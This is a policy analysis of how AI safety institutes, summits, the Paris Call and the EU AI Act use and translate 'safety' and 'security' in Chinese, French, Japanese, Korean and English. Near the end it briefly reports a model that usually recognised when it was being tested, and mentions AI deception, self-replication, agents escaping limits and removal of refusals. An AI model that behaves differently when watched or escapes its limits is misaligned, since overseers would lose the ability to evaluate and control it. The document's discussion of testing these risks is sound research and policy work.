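Chinese and American experts had already found that they needed to compare vocabulary. On 13 and 14 February 2025, the Tsinghua center and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held an unofficial dialogue in Munich, where Peter Kyle renamed the British institute on one of the same days. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 AI risk terms and then each defined nine of them.

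Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in May 2026. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation on the eve of the talks, the American participants called the subject "AI safety". Julian Gewirtz, who had worked on China policy in Biden's White House, said that both governments were hinting at results related to it. He recalled that Vance and others had mocked AI safety, and credited the change to Anthropic's Mythos model, which showed officials that dangerous capabilities already existed. So the word "safety" returned to American diplomacy about a year after Lutnick had removed it from the name of the American center. It returned because of the danger of cyberattacks, which the same officials would normally class as a security issue.

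The Chinese name for the subject did not need to change, because *anquan* means both safety and security. The party's study guide says that China holds exchanges and practical cooperation with major countries on *rengong zhineng anquan*, which its American translators rendered as "AI security". Sheehan, speaking English, used both words, calling Zhou's new standards body the "AI safety security working group".

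Two countries can discuss the same AI risk without being equally worried about it. Sheehan suggested that China thinks less than the United States about foreign terrorists who might use AI to make weapons, because its leaders mainly fear other states, above all the United States. Gewirtz disagreed. He described the party under Xi as unusually preoccupied with worst cases, and thought that any lack of concern about AI and biological weapons came from doubts about what AI adds to existing methods.

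Sheehan expected no grand bargain and recommended technical talks on how to test models. In such talks, the difference in practice matters more than the difference in words. He said Chinese companies do little voluntary testing for the most serious risks because they face so many legal requirements, while American companies have historically had few such requirements and have put more effort into voluntary tests. An American team that asked its Chinese counterparts how they test for *anquan* could get a full and honest answer describing 2,000 test questions, hardly any of which would concern what Mythos had shown.

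## China's counterpart institute and its Chinese and English names

On 11 February 2025, the day Vance dismissed hand-wringing about safety at the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions used a side event there to launch what they call China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. This gave foreign officials who want to compare tests with China an official partner. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), and its Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 (*Zhongguo rengong zhineng fazhan yu anquan yanjiu wangluo*), which means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, leaves out "research" and uses "association" instead of "network".

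### How the English name changed

The Chinese name is older than the launch, and its English version took time to settle. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) and *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, record early variants. Two centers at Tsinghua University in Beijing used further variants in their accounts of the Paris summit. The Institute for AI International Governance published *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), and Tsinghua CISS published *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), a bilingual record of remarks by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who speaks publicly for China's counterpart institute.

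| Date | Where the name appeared | English name |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Slide in a speech at the United Nations by Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI scientist | China AI Development and Safety Research Network |
| September 2024 | Earlier website with the same Chinese name | China AI Development and Safety Network |
| February 2025 | The association's website | China AI Safety and Development Association |
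| February 2025 | Fu Ying's remarks in Paris | Chinese AI Safety and Development Network |
| February 2025 | Tsinghua report of the launch, headline | China AI Development and Safety Association |
| February 2025 | The same report, last paragraph | China AI Safety and Development Association |

Singer and colleagues suggest that the association's founders put safety first in the English name to appeal to foreigners and development first in the Chinese name to suit priorities at home. The English names used in 2024 support this, because they follow the Chinese order, unlike the official English name of 2025. But if the founders had a strategy, they did not enforce it, since the Tsinghua institute used both orders on one page the day after the launch. By July 2026 it was using only the official name.

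Singer and colleagues also suggest that "association" avoided confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not joined. But "network" better conveys collaboration, which Fu said the name was meant to emphasise, according to Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*. Chinese translators can also render such a name literally. Later in 2025 Zeng helped to launch another body, whose Chinese name differs mainly in having "governance" instead of *anquan*. A page on the website of the Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University gives the body's English name as the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, which keeps "research", "network" and the Chinese word order.

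### The founding document and "AI security research institutions"

At the launch, the association presented a proposal for international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reprint in Chinese and English. The English version differs from the Chinese in similar ways.

| Chinese text | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能发展和安全治理 | AI development and *anquan* governance | "AI safety and governance" |
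| 安全研究网络 | *anquan* research networks | "associations" |
| 人工智能安全研究机构 | AI *anquan* research institutions | "national AI safety institutes" |
| 国际人工智能安全技术研究合作网络 | international cooperation network for research on AI *anquan* technology | "international AI security research networks" |

In the first row the translators dropped "development", so English readers don't learn that countries want to cooperate on developing AI as well as on safety and governance. In the last row they translated *anquan* as "security", although they had used "safety" in the sentence before and returned to it in the next proposal. Nothing in the Chinese explains the switch, since the proposal is about research on safeguards in general, with no particular emphasis on attackers.

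The third row probably explains an odd phrase on the association's website. In early February 2025, DigiChina found that the website described the association as representing China in dialogue with "AI security research institutions" abroad. None of the best-known institutes had "security" in its name then, and Kyle renamed the British one eight days after DigiChina published its article. The phrase looks like a word-for-word translation of the Chinese expression for foreign AI safety institutes, with *anquan* translated as "security" rather than "safety".

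By July 2026 the wording had changed. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) calls the association's partners abroad "AI safety research institutions". The British institute had become the AI Security Institute 17 months earlier and the American center had also dropped "safety" from its name, so the English used in China had moved in the opposite direction.

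### Why development comes with security

The two nouns in the Chinese name come from party doctrine, which uses the set phrases *tongchou fazhan he anquan* (统筹发展和安全), roughly "plan development and security together", and *fazhan yu anquan bingzhong* (发展与安全并重), which means giving the two equal weight. DigiChina describes the balance between them as one of Xi Jinping's core messages and finds it unsurprising that a Chinese institute has both goals.

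The doctrine can restrain regulators as well as companies. Singer and colleagues point out that the final version of the government's rules on generative AI, from July 2023, called for equal emphasis on development and security and was less restrictive than the draft. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, said at the launch event that China had always tried to balance the two when drafting laws. He said that security was meant to create good conditions for development, and that nobody should use it as an excuse to sacrifice development.

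Officials still reason this way. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced that the government would speed up AI legislation and set *anquan* standards for every stage of a model's life. Developers will have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. But Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under looser rules, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). The article's title compares the plan to a safety valve, which lets a boiler keep working without bursting.

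In this pairing, *anquan* includes accidents and loss of control. *从守安善用到全球普惠，这是中国AI的“操作系统”* (2026), a People's Daily Online commentary on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, lists biased algorithms, data leaks and AI agents that get out of control as the new risks, then invokes the principle of equal weight.

Yet writers in English often use "security" for the *anquan* in the doctrine. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi, opening the same conference, said China would balance development and security so that AI remained "safe, reliable and controllable". In the Chinese text of the speech, printed in People's Daily (2026), Xi asks how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. China Daily's *Charting an inclusive, open and secure path for global AI governance* (2026) uses "security" in the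 same question. Writing about a 2025 speech by Premier Li Qiang, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn put "development, security" in its headline, while Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote "development and safety".

The association's founders used "safety" instead, which made the body recognisable to foreign institutes but hid its link to the doctrine. Someone who knew "development and security" as a party slogan from reading many official speeches in English might not recognise it in "Safety and Development". Foreigners could also misread "development", which in the Chinese name means the development of AI but in the names of international bodies often means helping poorer countries. The founding document allows both readings, since its English title includes "inclusive development" and one of its six proposals is for leading countries to help others govern AI.

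When Britain founded its institute, it left the science ministry to promote AI. The American center now combines testing with promoting American industry, although "development" is not in its name.

### A coalition centred on Tsinghua

The association is a coalition of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number it uses.
- Peking University.
- The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng is a professor.
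- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute.
- Shanghai AI Lab, also government-backed.
- The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which helped to organise the launch.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry.
- The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another body under that ministry.

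CCID is the surprising member, because it has done little on AI and works mainly on industrial development, including support for the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues think it may provide administrative help, or may represent development interests to balance the members who care most about safety.

Fu said in Paris that many Chinese ministries, institutions and companies were working on the problem, and that a network, unlike a single institute, would let all of them take part. Singer and colleagues add a political reason. During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become the national institute, some with websites that purported to represent it, and a coalition spared the government from choosing among them.

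The website listed ten experts but no director. The best known is Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. Singer and colleagues quote his warning at the 2024 World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Yao thought the cause might be the nature of the computer or malicious people, so he feared both misalignment and misuse. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of extinction.

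These people are influential, but the association has few resources. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers, reports that in 2025 the association had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Singer and colleagues put the British institute's starting budget at £50 million a year, with more than 100 full-time staff.

### What the association has done in Shanghai

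The association's first major activity after its launch was a three-hour session on "Development and Safety" at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes it as the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. Huo Fupeng, an official of the state planning agency, said at the session that the institutions had founded the association "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed that support before. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

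The session also produced a new version of the pledge that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024. Its English title, "China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework", uses both words instead of choosing between them. Companies now promise to take part in international dialogue and to prevent "safety and security risks in frontier fields". The new version does not define those risks, and it drops the earlier references to AI agents and robots. Concordia AI found five new signatories, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round.

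The association held a smaller, private event at the 2026 conference. On the evening of 18 July, more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, discussed frontier AI and critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Yao named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over systems that work for long periods, and "cognitive erosion". Researchers from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab presented AI safety tests and a scheme for grading how well organisations manage AI safety.

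The choice of infrastructure reflected a wider shift in China. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, told the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion there of cybersecurity and infrastructure, especially of the dangers from frontier models. British ministers renamed their institute to stress such dangers, while the Chinese association began addressing them without changing its name.

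### Whether this is safety work

The association covers the same subject as the foreign AI safety institutes but does different work. Its founding document calls for warnings about systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and Yao's list includes both misuse and loss of control. Singer and colleagues note that this brings it closer to the original aims of the British and American institutes than some newer bodies are. But the British institute tests models itself, while the association mainly holds meetings and represents China abroad.

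Some members do test models. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework in 2025 for managing severe risks, including deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Researchers then checked 18 models against it. AI Frontiers reports that the lab used Inspect, the British institute's testing software.

CAICT's tests are more mixed. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes a platform that checks models' answers for gender bias, violence and breaches of "public order and morality". One of its tests apparently looks for "appeals for rights" by the AI, a possible sign that the system has aims of its own. In 2026 CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for a new round of assessments, which *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the translation newsletter ChinAI, calls "Safety/Security Assessments".

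Neither programme gives the association the role that the British institute has. The members did this work as separate institutions, and might have done it without the association. The state's requirements moved away from these risks for a time. According to IAPS, an initial draft of TC260's 2024 technical document mentioned AI deception and biological weapons as long-term risks, but the first draft of the national standard that followed did not.

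Official priorities help explain the gap between the association's concerns and its powers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of very advanced AI, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. In September 2026, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* still found that Chinese policymakers largely regarded AI as powerful but governable. AI Frontiers concludes that the government created a platform for engagement rather than the supervision system that the Third Plenum had called for. Wang's announcement of November 2026 may lead to such a system, but he did not give the association a part in it.

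### The institutes in Beijing and Shanghai

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), a city institute, looks more like the foreign institutes than the national association does. It opened in September 2024 under Zeng's leadership and answers to the city's economy and information technology bureau. Singer and colleagues say it functions as an AI safety institute for the city and appears to test Chinese models. DigiChina noted that the association's member list included neither this institute nor a similarly named Shanghai group dating from July 2024. The Beijing institute is still linked to the association through Zeng, who is one of the association's leading figures.

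The Beijing institute's Chinese name, 北京前瞻人工智能安全与治理研究院, pairs *anquan* with governance instead of development. It also contains *qianzhan* (前瞻), "forward-looking". The usual English name omits this word, but one translator rendered it as "Prospective".

English versions of the institute's description of itself also differ. In one on the Liu Chao Lab's website, the institute provides "solid security assurance" for AI innovation, and in another, "solid safety guarantees". The surrounding sentences match so closely that both translators must have worked from the same or nearly the same Chinese text.

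## France, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the international network

Japan, Canada, South Korea and France founded bodies to test or study advanced AI between February 2024 and early 2025. All four countries belong to the international network, which China has not joined. None of the four bodies appears to have changed its name by late 2026, although Britain and the United States had renamed theirs. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, and the new name does not include "security" either.

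| Country | Name in the national language | English name | Place in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | Prime minister's defence and national security secretariat; economy ministry's directorate for enterprise |
| Japan | AIセーフティ・インスティテュート (*AI sefuti insutityuto*) | AI Safety Institute | Office in a technology agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency; policy from the Cabinet Office |
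| South Korea | 인공지능안전연구소 (*ingong jineung anjeon yeonguso*) | AI Safety Institute, also AI Safety Research Institute | A state-funded laboratory under the science ministry |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI); Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (ICSIA) | As at left | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |

### France: evaluation and *sécurité*

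The French government announced its institute on 31 January 2025, shortly before the AI summit in Paris. The word *évaluation* in the institute's name refers to testing AI systems. *Sécurité* is less specific, because it can mean protection from either accidents or attackers.

The bodies behind the institute cover both meanings of *sécurité*. According to LNE (2025), France's national laboratory for measurement and testing, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security leads the institute with the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise. The institute's four members are LNE; ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, a public research institute for computer science; and PEReN, a state office that gives regulators technical help with digital platforms. In the secretariat's name, *sécurité* means national security, and in ANSSI's it means the protection of computer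 networks. But the first mission LNE lists for the institute is to evaluate reliability and performance, which also concerns safety because an unreliable system can hurt people even when no one attacks it.

In the French government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), ministers also presented the institute as a way to build public trust and called it a first in Europe, although Britain already had one.

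The French word *sûreté* would have pointed more clearly to safety. *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, called the British, American and Singaporean bodies *Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA* and complained that France had fallen behind them. The government's account does not explain why it preferred *sécurité*.

Translators had to choose between "safety" and "security" in English, and they chose "security". Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), from the state agency that promotes French universities abroad, went furthest in this direction, since "secure" suggests locking a system against intruders. INESIA's French name could mean either, and the French chose it two weeks before Kyle announced the name of Britain's AI Security Institute. The English translations would still naturally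 lead a reader to group the two institutes together.

### Japan: the English word in Japanese script

Japan founded its institute on 14 February 2024, exactly a year before Kyle's announcement. In its name, officials wrote the English words "Safety Institute" in katakana, the script Japanese uses for foreign words, instead of using *anzen* (安全), the ordinary Japanese word for safety.

Japan's Cabinet Office (2024) used both *anzen* and the English loanword *sefuti* in one sentence, explaining that, given growing international interest in the safety of AI (*AI no anzensei*), Japan had set up an AI *sefuti insutityuto*, as the United States and Britain had done. Japan probably borrowed the name to mark its institute as the counterpart of those two.

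The institute itself still uses both words. One slide in AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), a set of slides dated 1 July 2026, gives the institute's "Activity Map on AI Safety" two Japanese titles, one with *sefuti* and one with *anzensei*.

The borrowed word preserves the English distinction well, because *sefuti* contrasts clearly with *sekyuriti*. It also avoids suggesting *anzen hosho*, national security. But Japanese readers who do not follow the English debate learn little from it. The institute's scope is not fixed either, since its slides describe setting it flexibly, in line with developments at home and abroad, across effects on society, governance, AI systems, content and data.

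AISI Japan's three roles are to support the government with research, evaluation methods and standards, to act as a national hub for AI safety, and to work with foreign counterparts. Its report for 2024 contrasted this arrangement with Britain's, which put policy and technical decisions together in one department. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and the ministries set the policy, and the institute works out the standards and methods.

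Japan's AI Safety Institute works on both security and ordinary accidents. Ten ministries and agencies took part at the start, and twelve do now. They include the Defence Ministry, the National Police Agency and the Cabinet Secretariat's national security and cyber offices, although the institute's name does not mention security. The institute has also set up groups on health care and robotics, where companies, officials and specialists develop guidance for their own fields. The health care group would handle a hospital system that misreads a scan. In Britain, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle left such accidents to officials outside the country's institute.

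Two small changes suggest that Japanese officials now stress safety less. A headline in AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025), an earlier version of the slides, traced the institute to the Hiroshima AI Process, a Japanese initiative in the G7 group of large economies, and to Britain's AI Safety Summit. By July 2026 the headline no longer mentioned the summit, though a link to it remained below. In the slides' summaries of Japan's annual innovation strategies, the 2024 strategy had a heading on ensuring the *anzen* and *anshin* (peace of mind) of AI, while the nearest heading for 2025 is on ensuring its "appropriateness". These changes are weak evidence about the institute's work, which the slides still describe as AI safety throughout.

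### South Korea: the ordinary word for safety

The Korean name is the least ambiguous of the four. The OECD's online catalogue of AI policies lists it as 인공지능안전연구소, in which *anjeon* (안전) is the everyday word for safety. Korean has other words for computer security and national security, so a Korean reader would not expect an institute of *anjeon* to be mainly about either.

The last part of the Korea AI Safety Institute's Korean name, *yeonguso*, means "research institute". Its English website uses "AI Safety Institute" as the title but "AI Safety Research Institute" in the institute's description of itself. The institute has three offices, which deal with policy and external cooperation, evaluation, and research. Their job is to check that AI systems work reliably, reduce potential risks and promote the ethics of AI. The description does not mention attackers, misuse or national security.

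The Korea AI Safety Institute plans to help Korean AI companies become more competitive and enter the world market, which resembles the American center's duties more than the British institute's. On its recruitment page, *AISI Career*, the institute ties its tasks to the declaration from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul and promises research to predict new risks as the technology develops. That wording is broad enough to cover loss of control, although the institute does not use the term there. Applicants go through the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, the state-funded laboratory that houses the institute.

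### Canada: a name in two languages

Canada's institute needed both an English and a French name when it launched on 12 November 2024. The English name uses "Safety" where the French uses *sécurité*. The French institute's name also contains *sécurité*, but the word is "Security" in that institute's English name.

The launch showed how easily a name's meaning can change in translation. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) quotes the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, praising a "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security", although the title and the rest of the text use "Safety". In the French version, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2024), he uses the institute's correct French name. The English quotation was very probably translated from the French by someone who did not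 check the official name. CIFAR, the research organisation that runs part of the institute's programme, repeated the mistake in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). No English-speaking government had founded an AI security institute at the time, three months before Kyle spoke in Munich.

Canadian French can distinguish "safe" from "secure" with adjectives, but French speakers do not agree on which adjective means which. The Canadian government's Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group advises the institute on research priorities. In French, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes the group's subject as artificial intelligence that is *sécuritaire et sûre*, using *sécuritaire* for "safe" and *sûre* for "secure". French officials later used *sûre* for "safe". The ministry was inconsistent even at the launch, when it translated "safe and responsible"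 development as *sûrs et responsables*.

Canada's institute belongs to the innovation ministry and started with a budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. Through CIFAR it pays for research that scientists propose, and through the National Research Council it carries out projects for the government, on subjects such as cybersecurity. At the launch, officials mentioned the misuse of AI for disinformation, cyberattacks and election interference. The remit in the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* covers fraud, impersonation and systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". Hindering human oversight is a step towards loss of control, so the remit covers a risk that the American center's six duties leave out.

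The name "Canadian AI Safety Institute" was still in use on 13 October 2026. In the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promised cooperation between that institute and the "UK AI Security Institute". They called the arrangement a security partnership, which covers information about frontier risks, coordinated evaluations, technical standards and societal resilience.

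### The network drops "safety"

France, Japan, South Korea and Canada were founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, along with Australia, Kenya, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Commission. They launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, before France had created its institute, INESIA. The founders described themselves as safety institutes and "government mandated offices" so that countries without an institute could take part.

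The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) is a short text in which the word "safety" occurs 15 times and "security" once. The members wanted to advance AI safety, help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest solutions that would "minimize harm". They set out four areas of work:

- *Research* on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems.
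- *Testing*, including common methods and joint tests.
- *Guidance*, such as shared ways of interpreting test results.
- *Inclusion*, meaning the sharing of information and tools with countries at every level of development.

A year later the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December 2025, attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. The word "safety" appears there only in the network's old name, and "risk" and "harm" do not appear. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the network's mission was "to make trust the foundation of progress", and the government connected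 trust with faster adoption, new jobs and business growth.

The government did not explain why "safety" was removed from the name, but journalists noticed at once. MLex, a news service for regulatory specialists, reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

The network may have changed its name for two reasons, both inferred from the circumstances. The old name had become inaccurate, since the British and American members had dropped "safety" from their names and the French member never had it. The new name also suited the American center, which sits inside a measurement laboratory and had "standards" in its title. American officials who disliked "safety" could belong to a network for measurement without embarrassment.

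UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, was among the network's first publications that year under its new name. It lists eight points of agreement. Members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods so others can repeat the test, check the quality of their results, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work in one language and fail in another. The last point continues the founders' interest in linguistic diversity.

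They also listed questions they had not agreed on, including whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing under test could lead to harm in the world. For example, evaluators who test a model's knowledge of viruses might set out who could use that knowledge, what else they would need and how the model would help them. Some participants pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk, since many only record how a model scores on a public benchmark. The founders of the network, then named for AI safety, had assumed that tests were meant to reveal risks, but this became an open question under the new name.

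Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed a first guide to best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, keeping records and "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Work of this kind is useful for safety, whatever the network is called. If one institute gives a model a single attempt at each hacking task and another gives it ten attempts and better tools, they will report different scores for the same model, and a minister who reads only the lower score will underestimate the danger.

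The guide builds on a publication from NIST, the American center's parent agency. The members also published essays. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, with their tools and safeguards, as well as the models inside them. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details, such as data sets on weapons, that could help someone misuse a model. France's INESIA advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision their work will inform and what result would change it.

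The joint work on testing and guidance therefore continued after the change of name. But the founders had also wanted to suggest solutions, and the two accounts of 2026 cover only evaluation. Neither covers models that recognise when they are being tested, which is a problem for measurement as well as safety. The British institute later found that GPT-6.2 Astra usually recognised when it was being tested. The members have said they will turn next to AI agents, whose evaluators are likely to meet this problem often.

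Some members have not yet adopted the new name. In July 2026 the Japanese institute still used the name "AISI international network" in its slides, and the Canadian institute uses the original name on its website.

### Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments dropped "safety" from the titles of their AI summits before they dropped it from the name of any institute. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed with the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France with the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

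The word "safety" was prominent in the results of the Seoul summit, although it was not in the summit's title. Countries signed a statement of intent to cooperate on "AI Safety Science", which the network's founders said they were building on, and AI companies made the Frontier Safety Commitments. In their declaration, the leaders called for safe, innovative and inclusive AI.

The change was greater at the Paris summit. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed a declaration calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The British defence think tank RUSI wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Presentations on companies' safety frameworks and new security threats took place in hotels around the city, and delegates heard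 in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. RUSI also found little discussion of present harms, so the organisers had not simply shifted attention from long-term dangers to current ones.

Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* points out that the declaration does not mention the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. It also records that Britain did not sign partly because, in its view, the text did not deal with the harder questions about national security. Three days after the declaration, Kyle renamed the British institute to include the word "security".

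Unlike the summits, the experts' report gave "safety" a more prominent place in its title. In November 2024 CIFAR, which used the report as the first guide to its research priorities for the Canadian institute, still called it the "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI". The report's editors shortened the title before the January 2025 edition and moved "safety" nearer the front. In a French article for CIFAR, Brooks (2024) translated "safety" in the earlier title as *sécurité*, as the Canadian government had done in the institute's name. Independent scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, write the report, and they had less reason than ministers to worry that "safety" might sound hostile to business.

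### The Paris Call, with both words

Paris was also where "safety" returned to the title of an international declaration. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. Some of them agreed a declaration whose English title, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), has both words. The French title, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (Élysée, 2026), has only *sécurité*. The drafters could separate the ideas in French, because they wrote *sûre, sécurisée* in the opening sentence where the English has "safe, secure".

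Turkish has separate words for safety and security. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), a news agency report, translates the title with *emniyet* for safety and *güvenlik* for security, but its own headline uses only *güvenlik*.

The fullest text is in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories do not define "safety" or "security", or say which dangers belong under each. They say they will concentrate on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Kyle and the British institute's directors took two years to bring the same range of risks together under "security". Neither the declaration nor the British remit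 includes bias.

They made three main commitments:

- *Evaluation*: a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with technical standards. Signatories will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format, and recognise that the renamed network can help to make results comparable.
- *Responsibility*: compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers will disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and will build in ways to shut a model down, even during training and internal use.
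- *Warning*: rapid alerts about serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The commitment on warnings concerns "serious cyber and AI control incidents", so one reporting system would cover both a hacker who steals a model and an agent that escapes its limits. Developers also acknowledged the danger of someone removing a model's safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which deletes its tendency to refuse requests. That technique mainly affects open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and the signatories said they wanted to keep the benefits of such models.

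The promises leave companies considerable freedom. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and policy makers agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA's own name, Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, uses *sécurité* for what English-speaking researchers call AI safety.

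The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first named Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also named ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four research and campaign groups, among them Bengio's LawZero. The Dutch ministry's list of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI and the four groups. The declaration remained open to new signatures.

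South Korea is on neither list, although its institute has the clearest safety name of the four. According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign either, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Britain, Canada, France and Japan are therefore the only signatories among the network's ten members. Two of the leading American developers also signed.

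## The European Union: one AI law in twenty-four languages

Differences in wording between languages matter more in the European Union's AI Act than in the Paris Call, because the Act is legally binding. It applies to companies in 27 countries and exists in 24 languages. In several of these languages, including German and Spanish, the ordinary word for "safety" also means "security", so a company in Munich might in theory have different duties from one in Dublin. This could happen in only a few places, because the drafters usually put a definition, a compound or a second noun next to the ambiguous word.

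The act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that control machinery or help to select job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. It does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover one of the main things British ministers meant by "security" in 2025.

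### How judges read a law with 24 versions

Every language version of an EU law is equally authentic, so none is legally the original, even if officials did most of the drafting in English. In *CILFIT* (1982) the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that interpreting EU law involves comparing the language versions, so a lawyer in Munich cannot rely on the German text alone. The court added that legal terms may have different meanings in EU law and national law.

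If the versions conflict, judges look to the purpose and general scheme of the law rather than simply following one language or the majority. The court held in *Bouchereau* (1977) that a text must have one meaning throughout the EU, and that judges should find it in this way. An earlier case, *Stauder* (1969), concerned cheap butter for people on welfare. The German version required buyers to show a coupon with their name on it, while other versions required only a coupon that referred to the person concerned. A man in Ulm objected to giving his name to a shopkeeper. The court chose the less demanding reading because it was enough to achieve the purpose of the butter scheme.

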